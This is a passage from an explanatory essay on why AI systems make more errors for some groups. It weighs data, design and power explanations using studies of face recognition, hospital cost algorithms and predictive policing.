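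An audit then finds that the model subtracts 0.1 for each year of a long career gap. Of the female candidates, 40% had gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, averaging one year. The penalty lowers women's scores by 0.1 on average and men's by 0.01. Smart and Kasirzadeh trace the difference to the expectation that women will do most of the childcare. Their proposed remedies include limiting the credit for continuous experience, adding 500 profiles of successful executives who took career breaks, and having a person review candidates who rank low mainly because of a gap. All of these change the model, the data or the company's procedures and leave the division of childcare as it is. A structural explanation can thus lead engineers to a fix they are able to make but would not have found from the breakdown of scores. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations are not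 useful in every case.

### Two causes and one gap

The two-group example is structured like Garfinkel's class. In it, the feature x equalled the outcome in 90% of the 900 cases from group A and was the opposite of the outcome in 90% of the 100 cases from group B. A model that receives only x has to apply the same rule to both groups, so their error rates always add up to 100%. Group B did badly because it was the smaller of two groups that needed opposite rules, and nobody could discover that by studying B's cases alone.

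Now suppose the groups are equal, with 500 cases each. The outcome equals x in 450 cases from A and 50 from B, or half of all cases, so x alone doesn't help predict the outcome. A model trained to estimate probabilities would give every case a 50% chance of either outcome. If it guesses on that basis, it will get half of each group wrong.

Alternatively, engineers could keep the original 900 and 100 cases and add group membership as a second input. The model could then follow x for group A and reverse it for group B, and would err on only 10% of the cases in each group.

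| Training cases | Model receives only x | Model receives x and the group |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | A 10%, B 90% | A 10%, B 10% |
| 500 from A, 500 from B | A 50%, B 50% | A 10%, B 10% |

By Woodward's definition, the mix of data and the choice of inputs are both causes of the original 80-point gap, because changing either one alone removes all 80 points. One person could therefore blame the data for the whole gap and another could blame the design, with equally good evidence. If the model already receives group membership, however, changing the mix removes nothing. Averaging these results would assign 40 points to each cause, even though no repair would remove 40 points.

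Adding group membership as an input is a better repair than balancing the data. It lowers group B's error rate to 10% and leaves group A's at 10%, whereas balancing closes the gap partly by raising A's error rate from 10% to 50%. How much the imbalance in the data explains also depends on the question. It is only part of the reason B's error rate is 90% rather than 10%, because balancing would lower that rate only to 50%.

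### Why causes that interact have no fixed shares

The geneticist Lewontin made the general argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. It makes equally little sense to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

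Scientists often avoid this problem by studying variation. They ask what proportion of the differences between plants is associated with differences in fertiliser, and what proportion with differences in water. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which conditions are common in the population they study.

The same thing can happen with error gaps. A market might have 100 AI products, each built like one of the four combinations in the table above. Half have the uneven data, and 90% of each half lack the group input. This leaves 45 products with a gap of 80 points and 55 with none. An analysis of variance attributes 82% of the variation in gaps to the data, 9% to the inputs and 9% to their interaction. In a second market, the models work the same way, but 90% of the products have the uneven data and half lack the group input. Again 45 products have the gap, but the analysis now attributes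 9% of the variation to the data and 82% to the inputs.

Lewontin also showed that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. Suppose that, of 100 products, half have the uneven data and, independently, half lack the group input. The 25 products with both conditions have the gap. If a rule forbade every developer to use group membership, all 100 products would lack the group input. The number with the gap would double to 50, and the variance would rise by a third.

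He was arguing against the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. He pointed out that a trait can be completely heritable in one population and still change entirely when the environment does. Likewise, even if differences in data accounted for all the variation in error gaps between existing models, a change in design might still close the gaps. For the same reason, the finding that LAION-400M predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP does not mean that data causes a fixed share of the bias.

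Assigning each cause a share of an error makes sense when the causes' effects add up, so that each makes the same difference whatever the others are. That seems to be the exception in this field. In two cases, the effect of a design choice depended on the data. Privacy protection sharply reduced accuracy on handwritten 8s when they were rare in the training data, but hardly affected accuracy on the common digits. Enlarging a CLIP model reduced its gender skew when it was trained on OpenAI's data and increased it when it was trained on LAION's.

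Explanations can still compete under Lewontin's argument. He distinguished dividing credit among interacting causes from finding out which of two alternative causes was at work. The second kind of question may include whether a product failed on a face because the photograph was too dark or because the training data lacked similar faces. A tester can investigate this by taking a better photograph.

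### Near causes and distant causes

When several causes are real, people still have to choose which to mention and which to change. Harding and colleagues discuss the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a road death, which a physician might blame on a haemorrhage, a barrister on the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder on a faulty brake and a town planner on the tall shrubs at the bend. They argue that these answers describe different parts of one causal picture, and that the best one depends on what the listener has to decide. If a thatched house burns down during a drought, a neighbour deciding whether to replace his own thatch needs to hear about the roof, while someone thinking of moving to a wetter region needs to hear about the drought.

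The best defence of concentrating on data and design is that engineers can change them. An engineer can collect more photographs or alter an objective before a product's release, but cannot reform universities or redistribute the ownership of technology companies. Microsoft nearly closed its gap in the *Gender Shades* tests without any such reform. Even remedies aimed at power, such as a new law, do not affect a model's errors until someone changes the data, the design, the tests or the way people use the system.

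However, the cause nearest to the error is not necessarily the right explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed, among other criteria, that one explanation is better than another if it screens the other off. Harding and colleagues object that this would always favour the later link in a causal chain. For AI, the later link would be the model's weights. Once training has fixed them, the training data have no further influence on the model's answers, so anyone who dismissed power merely because the data screen it off would also have to dismiss the data.

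A distant cause can matter a great deal if its effect does not depend on a series of coincidences. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) recounts a contrasting example from the philosopher David Lewis, who imagines writing a strong letter of recommendation that wins one candidate a job. That candidate displaces a second, who displaces a third, who goes to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child, who later dies. The letter is a cause of the death, but only through an elaborate set of coincidences, and almost any change in the circumstances would have broken the connection.

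Some evidence suggests that the skew in face data is more like Haslanger's treat than Lewis's letter. Lighter-skinned people predominated in both of the older test collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, and LAION-400M has a similar skew. If different teams keep arriving at similar mixtures, one engineer's oversight probably isn't the explanation. But this does not show that unequal power is responsible. The teams may have drawn on places and websites where most people are white, and anyone who holds the power view still has to explain why they used those sources and not others.

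Defenders of the power view have a strong reply to the engineers: if the distant cause is left alone, the gap will return. Engineers can correct one product's dataset, but people with the same incentives will collect the next one. Stinson describes how errors can also feed back into data. In her hypothetical case, a recommendation system shows users too few works by minority authors. Even readers who would have liked those works do not find them, so ratings and sales stay low and the authors cannot fund new ones. A later system trained on those ratings would have even less evidence of demand for such works. Adding ratings to the dataset once would not stop this process.

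The gap need not return, though. A company could require its engineers to check every new dataset and model for each group, and the gap might then stay closed even under the same owners. The rule would last only as long as someone was willing and able to enforce it, perhaps despite a release deadline. Enforcement is a question about power, but a much narrower one than who controls the technology industry.

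### What the two sides still disagree about

Separating the questions these explanations answer settles part of the dispute. It can be true both that the data were skewed and that the people who collected them had no reason to include a particular group, and evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other. The explanations conflict when someone claims that only one of them matters.

How much power matters once the data are fixed is an open empirical question. Existing examples show that power can cause errors other than through the data, but not how large those effects are.

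It is also unclear how long repairs last. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* retested the three criticised companies only once, so it could not show whether the improvement lasted in later products or extended to groups nobody had audited. To find out, researchers would have to follow products through several versions and compare results for groups that auditors had publicised with results for groups they had not.

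Who is responsible for the error is a separate dispute, because almost everyone in the chain may have helped cause it. Branford and Kraft adopt McKeown's conclusion that agents with the power to change an unjust structure are morally responsible for doing so. That conclusion places more responsibility on executives and legislators than on the engineer closest to the fault. An opponent can accept the whole causal account and still argue that the engineer has a duty to repair a known fault, regardless of who else has failed to act.

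## Tests that separate a shortage of data from other causes

When a model makes more mistakes for one group, collecting more examples of that group might close the gap, narrow it or have no effect. Outsiders could not tell which from the repairs that followed *Gender Shades*, because they could not separate the effects of new training data from those of changes to the models. Researchers who train their own models can change one thing at a time and estimate how much extra data would help before anyone pays to collect it.

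### Noise, model bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's errors into three parts. The definitions involve training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and comparing its predictions with those of the best possible rule. That rule predicts as well as the available measurements allow.

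- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible rule would make. Two patients can have identical records and different outcomes, and no model that receives only those records can tell them apart.
- **Model bias** is the error that arises when the model's typical prediction, the majority vote of all its trained versions, differs from the best rule's prediction. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has this fault however many points it is fitted to. This is "bias" in its statistical sense.
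- **Variance** is the error that comes from the luck of the sample. Individual versions of the model depart from the typical prediction, usually because they learned from too few examples.

For each group,

error = noise + model bias + variance

and for groups 0 and 1,

error gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (model bias₀ − model bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms have weights that can be negative. For example, variance can reduce error when the typical prediction is wrong, because a version of the model that happens to predict differently is right.

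More examples of the affected group reduce variance, a more flexible model can reduce model bias, and only new measurements reduce noise. If the noise differs between two groups, a model can give them equal errors only if it receives more information or does worse than the best rule for at least one of them. Chen and colleagues criticize many fairness methods for doing the latter, and argue that in medicine it is hard to justify making predictions worse for some patients to equalize error rates.

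Whether an error counts as noise or model bias depends on what information counts as available. In the earlier two-group example, a model that followed the feature x was wrong about 90% of group B. If the best rule can use group membership, as Chen and colleagues' definitions allow, it is wrong about only 10% of group B, and the other 80 percentage points come from model bias. If nobody has recorded group membership, the best rule also follows x, and all 90 points are noise. Whether an error is unavoidable therefore depends on what people chose to measure.

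### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the number of training examples, n, increases. Chen and colleagues fit curves of the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It includes noise and any model bias that persists, so a learning curve can separate a shortage of data from other causes but not those causes from one another.

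Suppose the error is 0.05 + n^(−0.5) for group 0 and 0.10 + n^(−0.5) for group 1.

| Training examples | Error, group 0 | Error, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from group 0 and 400 from group 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 from each group | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 400 from each group | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Raising group 1 to 10,000 examples removes 0.04 of the 0.09 gap, so the shortage of data caused that part. The remaining 0.05 would persist with any amount of data. Discarding 9,600 examples from group 0 also reduces the gap to 0.05, but it does so by making the model worse for group 0. Anyone who rebalances a dataset should therefore report both groups' errors as well as the difference.

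In practice nobody knows the formula in advance, and the floor is hard to estimate from small samples. A tester with 400 examples from group 1 could train on 100, 200 and 400 of them and measure errors of 0.200, 0.171 and 0.150. A curve with no floor passes through the first and last points and misses the middle one by less than 0.003. But it predicts an error of 0.077 at 10,000 examples, when the true figure is 0.11. The tester would wrongly expect more data to cut the gap to less than 0.02.

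The calculation also assumes that each group's error depends only on its own examples. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, errors rose for both, because neither model could learn from the other group's examples. Fitting a shared model better to one group can also raise another group's error, as in the two-group example, where balancing the data raised group A's error rate from 10% to 50%.

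### Incomes, deaths and book reviews

Chen and colleagues applied these methods to three real datasets. From census records of 32,561 Americans, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, without using the person's sex as an input. The model's error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, give or take 6.9. This is unsurprising, since 30% of the men and only 10% of the women earned that much, so always guessing "less" would be wrong three times as often for men.

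A model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the difference in missed high earners by 40%. Fitted curves suggest that unlimited data would reduce it further, from 6 points to about 4, but would leave the difference in false positives, people wrongly predicted to be high earners, at about 8 points. One method put the noise at between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, so much of the remaining gap may be due to noise.

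Chen and colleagues then looked for the groups in which the model's error rates for men and women differed most. Among managers and executives, it missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in other occupations, where it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. The available facts about managers may explain men's salaries better than women's. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than data on more people.

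The second study predicted which of 25,879 intensive care patients would die in hospital, using notes from their first 48 hours. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%, so a group's size alone does not determine how accurate the model is for it. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other". Chen and colleagues estimated that more notes would not help these patients, and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories. The figures for small groups are uncertain, however, because the data include only 832 Hispanic patients, about 86 of whom died, and only some of the 832 had cancer.

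A shortage of data mattered most in the third study, in which a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings) was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Chen and colleagues then kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and gradually raised the number for women's books from 10% to 100% of that. The error for women's books fell far below that for men's.

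This is good evidence that scarcity caused the original gap, although the groups' error rates evidently still differed when their numbers were equal. The fitted curves are less convincing because they put the floor at about 0.001 for both groups, which would mean that a model with enough data could predict almost every reader's rating exactly.

All three studies treat the recorded answers as correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in labels and problems with where the data came from. If employers underpaid women, a model that predicted everyone's income perfectly would have no error gap, and an employer who used it to set salaries would keep underpaying them.

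### Face recognition trained on balanced data

A face recognition program converts each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and treats the photographs as showing the same person if the similarity score reaches a threshold. False positives and false negatives are both usually more common among women than among men. A common explanation is that training collections contain too few women, and researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology have tested it.

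*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reviews work by Vítor Albiero and colleagues. In one experiment, they built five training sets, each with about 22,500 people and 1.9 million photographs, and varied only the proportion of women. They trained the same type of network on each set and tested it on police mugshots. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that each network recognised when set to wrongly match only one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

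| Women in training set | White men | White women | Gap | Black men | Black women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 4.56 | 99.81 | 97.88 | 1.93 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 2.70 | 99.78 | 98.58 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 1.79 | 99.72 | 98.44 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 1.02 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | −6.80 | 94.79 | 98.35 | −3.56 |

Training on equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy, and the review correctly concludes that nothing supports the belief that it would. But the table also contains good evidence that skewed data causes part of the gap. Among white people, the gap fell from 4.56 points to 1.79 as the proportion of women in the training set rose from zero to half, and only the mix of people had changed. Closing the gap completely would take a training set with far more women than men, and most of the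 loss in accuracy would fall on men. Moving from 75% to 100% women raised accuracy for white women by 0.14 points and lowered it for white men by 7.68.

The effect of balance also depended on the training objective. In another comparison, Albiero and colleagues removed photographs of men from the VGGFace2 collection until the sexes were equally represented. This raised the program's accuracy on Black women from 70.1% to 84.8% with one standard objective, but lowered it from 86.7% to 82.8% with another. A team that had tried only one objective would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about balancing.

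These experiments varied sex but not race, so they cannot rule out a shortage of training faces as a cause of racial gaps. *Frequency Matters* (2025), a study of how fine and coarse image detail affects bias, cites other researchers who observed that imbalance in the training data is a cause.

### Test photographs matched on hair

If a gap in error rates remains after balanced training, the cause may lie in the test photographs. Albiero and colleagues used a program to mark the face in each cropped mugshot. The face filled 45% to 70% of the picture for most men but only 25% to 45% for most women, partly because women's hair covered their ears and the sides of their faces. The researchers then masked the outer parts of all the pictures and selected men's photographs that showed about as much face as the women's. Among both Black and white people, women's false negative rate fell to the same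 level as men's or slightly lower, even though the face recognition program had been trained on a collection with too few women.

False positives remained more common for women. Albiero and colleagues suspected that women's faces resemble one another more than men's do for biological reasons. But *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) found that variety in facial hair reduces false positives for men, because two men look less alike if only one has a beard.

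To test this, they removed photographs of bald and bearded people. They then matched each woman's photograph with a man's in which hair covered almost the same area. They measured the gap as the difference between women's and men's average similarity scores, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The table gives this measure for pairs of photographs of different people, where a larger value means a larger gap in false positives.

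| Training data | People tested | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| More men than women | Black | 0.509 | 0.129 |
| More men than women | White | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Equal numbers | Black | 0.410 | 0.085 |
| Equal numbers | White | 0.287 | 0.113 |

In all four cases, matching removed at least 89% of the gap for pairs of photographs of the same person, which determine false negatives. Balanced training without matching had no consistent effect.

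The result for Black people's false positives is strong, but the others are less secure. Matching reduced the original sets of about 11,000 to 56,000 photographs to only 2,127 of each sex for Black people and 684 for white people. Bhatta and colleagues compared their results with 1,000 random subsets of the same size. They considered chance highly unlikely if a result was more than one standard deviation from the random average, but about a third of random results would normally be that far away. With the program trained on more men, the false positive result was almost 20 standard deviations from the average for Black people, but only 1.7 for white people.

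The software that detected beards was also unreliable. In a check, it correctly identified 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven Black men, so the experiment probably excluded many clean-shaven Black men as bearded.

### Facial hair in the training data

Beards allow an unusually clean test of training data, because the same man can appear with and without one. For *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) found 5,000 men with 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded photographs each. They used 12 photographs of each man for training, varied how many showed a beard, and kept the same 60,000 photographs of women. They trained the network five times on each mix.

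They measured accuracy as the gap between the program's scores for same-person pairs and different-person pairs, again relative to the spread of the scores, so higher numbers are better. These are the results after training on six clean-shaven and six bearded photographs of each man.

| Test photographs | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 5.18 | 5.34 |
| One clean-shaven, one bearded | 5.36 | 5.00 |
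| Both bearded | 6.00 | 5.65 |

Balanced training helped most with the hardest case, white men who had a beard in only one photograph. Their score was 4.52 after training on bearded photographs alone, 4.76 after training on clean-shaven photographs alone and 5.00 after balanced training, though it was still the lowest in the table.

More data did not close the gap either. A program trained on 12 million photographs, 100 times as many as before, scored 11.01 for Black men with beards in both photographs and 7.95 for white men with a beard in one. Scores improved for everyone, but the gap between these two cases grew from 1.00 to 3.06. This comparison is less controlled than the first because the larger collection also contained different people.

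The table shows that the program did better on white men when both photographs showed clean-shaven faces and better on Black men in the other two cases. Two honest auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which race the program favours if one tested mostly clean-shaven men and the other mostly bearded men.

### Skin tone within one group

Comparisons between Black and white people mix the effects of skin tone with those of face shape, hairstyle and camera exposure. The Notre Dame and Florida Tech review describes a study by K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues that included only African American men, to isolate skin tone. They compared two sets of photograph pairs, with each pair showing two different men. One set had similarity scores so high that only about one in 10,000 pairs would reach them, which made these pairs the most likely to cause false positives. The other set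 had average scores. If darker skin caused false positives, darker faces should have been more common in the high-scoring set.

Three people rated each face on a six-step scale based on the Fitzpatrick scale. The ratings hardly differed between the two sets, and the same was true for a second recognition program. The main result did not change when the researchers repeated the study with six raters and an automatic measure, after correcting the colours against the grey background of the mugshots. Among 150 photographs of one man, the automatic measure had mostly given ratings from I to III (the lighter half of the scale) before the correction, but most were between III and V afterwards.

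The study is good evidence against the common claim that false positives simply increase with darker skin. But its range is limited, since almost none of the men had ratings of I or II, and it provides no evidence about women or false negatives. Skin tone could also still have an indirect effect through lighting. Ozturk and colleagues cite earlier work in which two overexposed or two underexposed photographs received higher scores, causing more false positives. A camera set up for light skin could underexpose dark skin. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) investigates this possibility in experiments that match photographs of white and African American women on facial brightness.

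### One threshold for everyone

All these error rates depend on the threshold, and operators normally use the same one for everybody. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that a single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. Grother (2026), a NIST researcher who tests these systems, gives an example in the talk *Face Recognition*. At a single worldwide threshold, one algorithm mistook two Eastern European men aged 20 to 35 for the same person about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two West African men in that age range about once in 1,550.

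A higher threshold for West African men would bring their false positive rate down to the Eastern European level without new data or a new model, but it would also give them more false negatives. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives, which protects that group but gives everyone more false negatives.

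Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic gaps in face recognition persisted in September's results. NIST describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says they generally produce more false positives for African and Asian people, women, the old and the very young. Some developers have reduced these differences since 2019, and the size of the gaps varies greatly between algorithms. In searches of a large database, one algorithm produced false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, while another kept every group's rate within three times that of Eastern European women.

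Part of the 200-fold difference arose because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more than three times as many chances of a wrong match within her own group. After adjusting for this, the difference is still about 60-fold. Operators who decide whose photographs go into a database therefore affect who suffers false positives, even if the algorithm never changes.

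NIST's *FRTE Demographics* separates the causes of the two kinds of error. False negatives depend strongly on photograph quality, including whether the lighting suits dark skin and whether the camera suits a tall or short person. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs. The explanation in NIST's 2025 slides, which is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result, combines the data and design views: developers did not train the algorithms on diverse faces, and did not train them to equalise false positives.

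Tests of finished products are generally weak at separating a shortage of data from other causes. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), which examined five commercial services, points out that observation alone cannot show whether a bias is in the algorithm or in the test data.

*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) studies likelihood ratios, which measure for a court how much more probable a similarity score is if two pictures show the same person than if they show different people. When the researchers converted scores to ratios in the same way for everybody, the ratios overstated the evidence against Indian and Black people and understated it against white people. The direction of these errors was the same in two collections of real faces, but the ratios differed between groups by a factor of between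 6 and 15 in one collection and only about 2 in the other.

### What matching leaves unexplained

The hair experiments show that unequal test photographs can create an error gap that balanced training does not remove, so the gap alone is not evidence that the training data were skewed. Some of the lost accuracy is noise in Chen and colleagues' sense. If hair hides part of a face, more photographs of other people will not reveal it, although a second picture of the same person with the hair pulled back might.

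A cause outside the training data can still be social. Fashion and custom influence who wears long hair or a beard. Developers decide how tightly to crop a picture, and operators decide whether to take another one and where to set the threshold for a match. Attributing an error to hairstyle also doesn't help a woman whom an airport gate fails to recognise.

A matched test shows whether a program does equally well on men and women when their photographs contain similar information. An unmatched test shows whom the program's errors affect in ordinary use, provided that the test photographs resemble those in use. A developer could therefore sell a program that passes the matched test but still fails women more often.

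This is a reason to investigate the power view, but it does not yet confirm it, because none of these experiments changed who decided on cropping, cameras or thresholds. A researcher could test the view by letting women who had experienced false negatives set the rules for photographs at some gates, keeping the usual rules at others, and comparing the error rates.

### A table of tests

The three views can often predict different results from the same intervention. The table assumes a tester changes one thing and reports both groups' errors. Because data and design interact, it is better to repeat each test with at least two models or training sets.

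| Test | Data view predicts | Design view predicts | Power view predicts | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add data for the group with more errors | The gap mostly closes | Part of the gap remains and depends on the model or objective | The gap may close now but returns in later products if incentives stay the same | Why the data were scarce, or whether the remaining gap is noise or model bias |
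| Rebalance the data without changing the total | The gap shrinks as the mix becomes more suitable | The same change helps under some objectives and fails under others | Gaps caused by poor testing or unsuitable rules remain | Whether a larger dataset could have helped one group without harming the other |
| Swap the model, as in comparisons of architectures, and keep the data | The gap changes little | The gap changes substantially | Developers adopt the fairer model mainly when buyers or critics can make them | Whether the new model would also be fairer with different data |
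| Match the test cases | Most of the gap remains if the training data are skewed | Most of the gap remains if the model handles equally informative cases differently | The gap may vanish in the test but persist in use, where others set the conditions | How often each group suffers errors in ordinary use |
| Change the label, for example from medical costs to illness | The gap shrinks if the old label recorded the groups unequally | The gap changes because the developer has chosen a different target | The gap shrinks most if the old label served the people who chose it | Which label is the right one |
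| Measure more variables | The gap shrinks if the old records described one group poorly | The gap shrinks only if the model can use the new information | The largest gains go to groups whose needs nobody considered when choosing the old measurements | Whether the remaining error is unavoidable or another measurement would reduce it |

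## When labels mislead, or record an unjust world accurately

Most accuracy tests score a model against the same kind of label it learned to predict. If that label is only a proxy, the model can pass these tests while making systematic errors about what the developer needs to know.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores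 and label, as well as records of the patients' later health.

The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients.

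The algorithm did not receive race as an input. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and it predicted these about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and the demands of work, and to patients' mistrust of doctors and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients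 accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

More records of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient are equally ill, but patients with their medical histories cost an average of $10,000 and $8,200 a year, respectively. A model trained on few records might estimate both figures badly, but with unlimited records it would learn both exactly and reliably rank the Black patient lower. Leaving out race does not prevent this, because the inputs include the previous year's costs and procedures, which already reflect the difference in care. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own records of nearly 3.7 million patients, so the hospital's smaller sample had not caused it.

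### What a new label achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

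These figures became famous, but no working algorithm produced the second one. The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
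|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, though the new group accounted for somewhat less of the total spending. This is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity, since the patients, the inputs and the training method stayed the same. The share is still far from 46.5%, perhaps partly because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm can only predict.

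Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a fix. In its national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from existing records, and the study does not report how many more Black patients later received care.

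Obermeyer and colleagues describe the repair as a change to the data, though choosing a label is also a matter of design and power. The repair does not require a vast new dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels. Its developers report that, in a test on the same three labels, data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased one.

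Hospitals may not make these checks. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) argues that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government narrows its requirements. He therefore writes for the executives who buy these tools, offering a checklist for auditing a product before purchase and sample contract clauses. He notes that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

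### Recorded crimes as a proxy for crime

Police records are a proxy for crime, much as costs are a proxy for illness. An offence is recorded only if an officer sees it or somebody reports it, so the records also reflect where officers patrol and how much residents trust the police. If software sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, officers may record more crimes there simply because more of them are looking.

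In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated where drug users lived in Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

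The researchers then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software, on the police records for 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

People do not always use or sell drugs where they live, so the survey estimates are an imperfect standard. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. This defence is reasonable but weaker for the other 35%. PredPol also did not predict drug crime in practice. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because, unlike most offences, it had a survey to compare with the records.

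### How a feedback loop works

In an invented example, two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, and a patrol discovers an offence on one visit in ten. Police patrolled A more often in the past, so they start with 60 recorded crimes there and 40 in B. They now make 100 visits a week. The table shows the average result after ten weeks under three rules.

| Rule for sending patrols | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records |
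|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten weeks | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Divide visits in proportion to records | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Send every visit to the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Divide visits equally | 110 | 90 | 55% |

Under the proportional rule, police visit district A 60 times a week and record six crimes there, while they visit district B 40 times and record four. The new records have the same 60:40 split as the old ones, so they seem to confirm a difference that does not exist. Sending every patrol to the district with more recorded crime makes the false difference grow, and only visiting both districts equally brings the records closer to the truth.

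*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the proportional rule using an urn model from probability theory. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. A ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its probabilities depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. The police therefore do not learn that the rates are equal, however long the process runs. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the share has about a 95% chance of settling between 50% and 70%.

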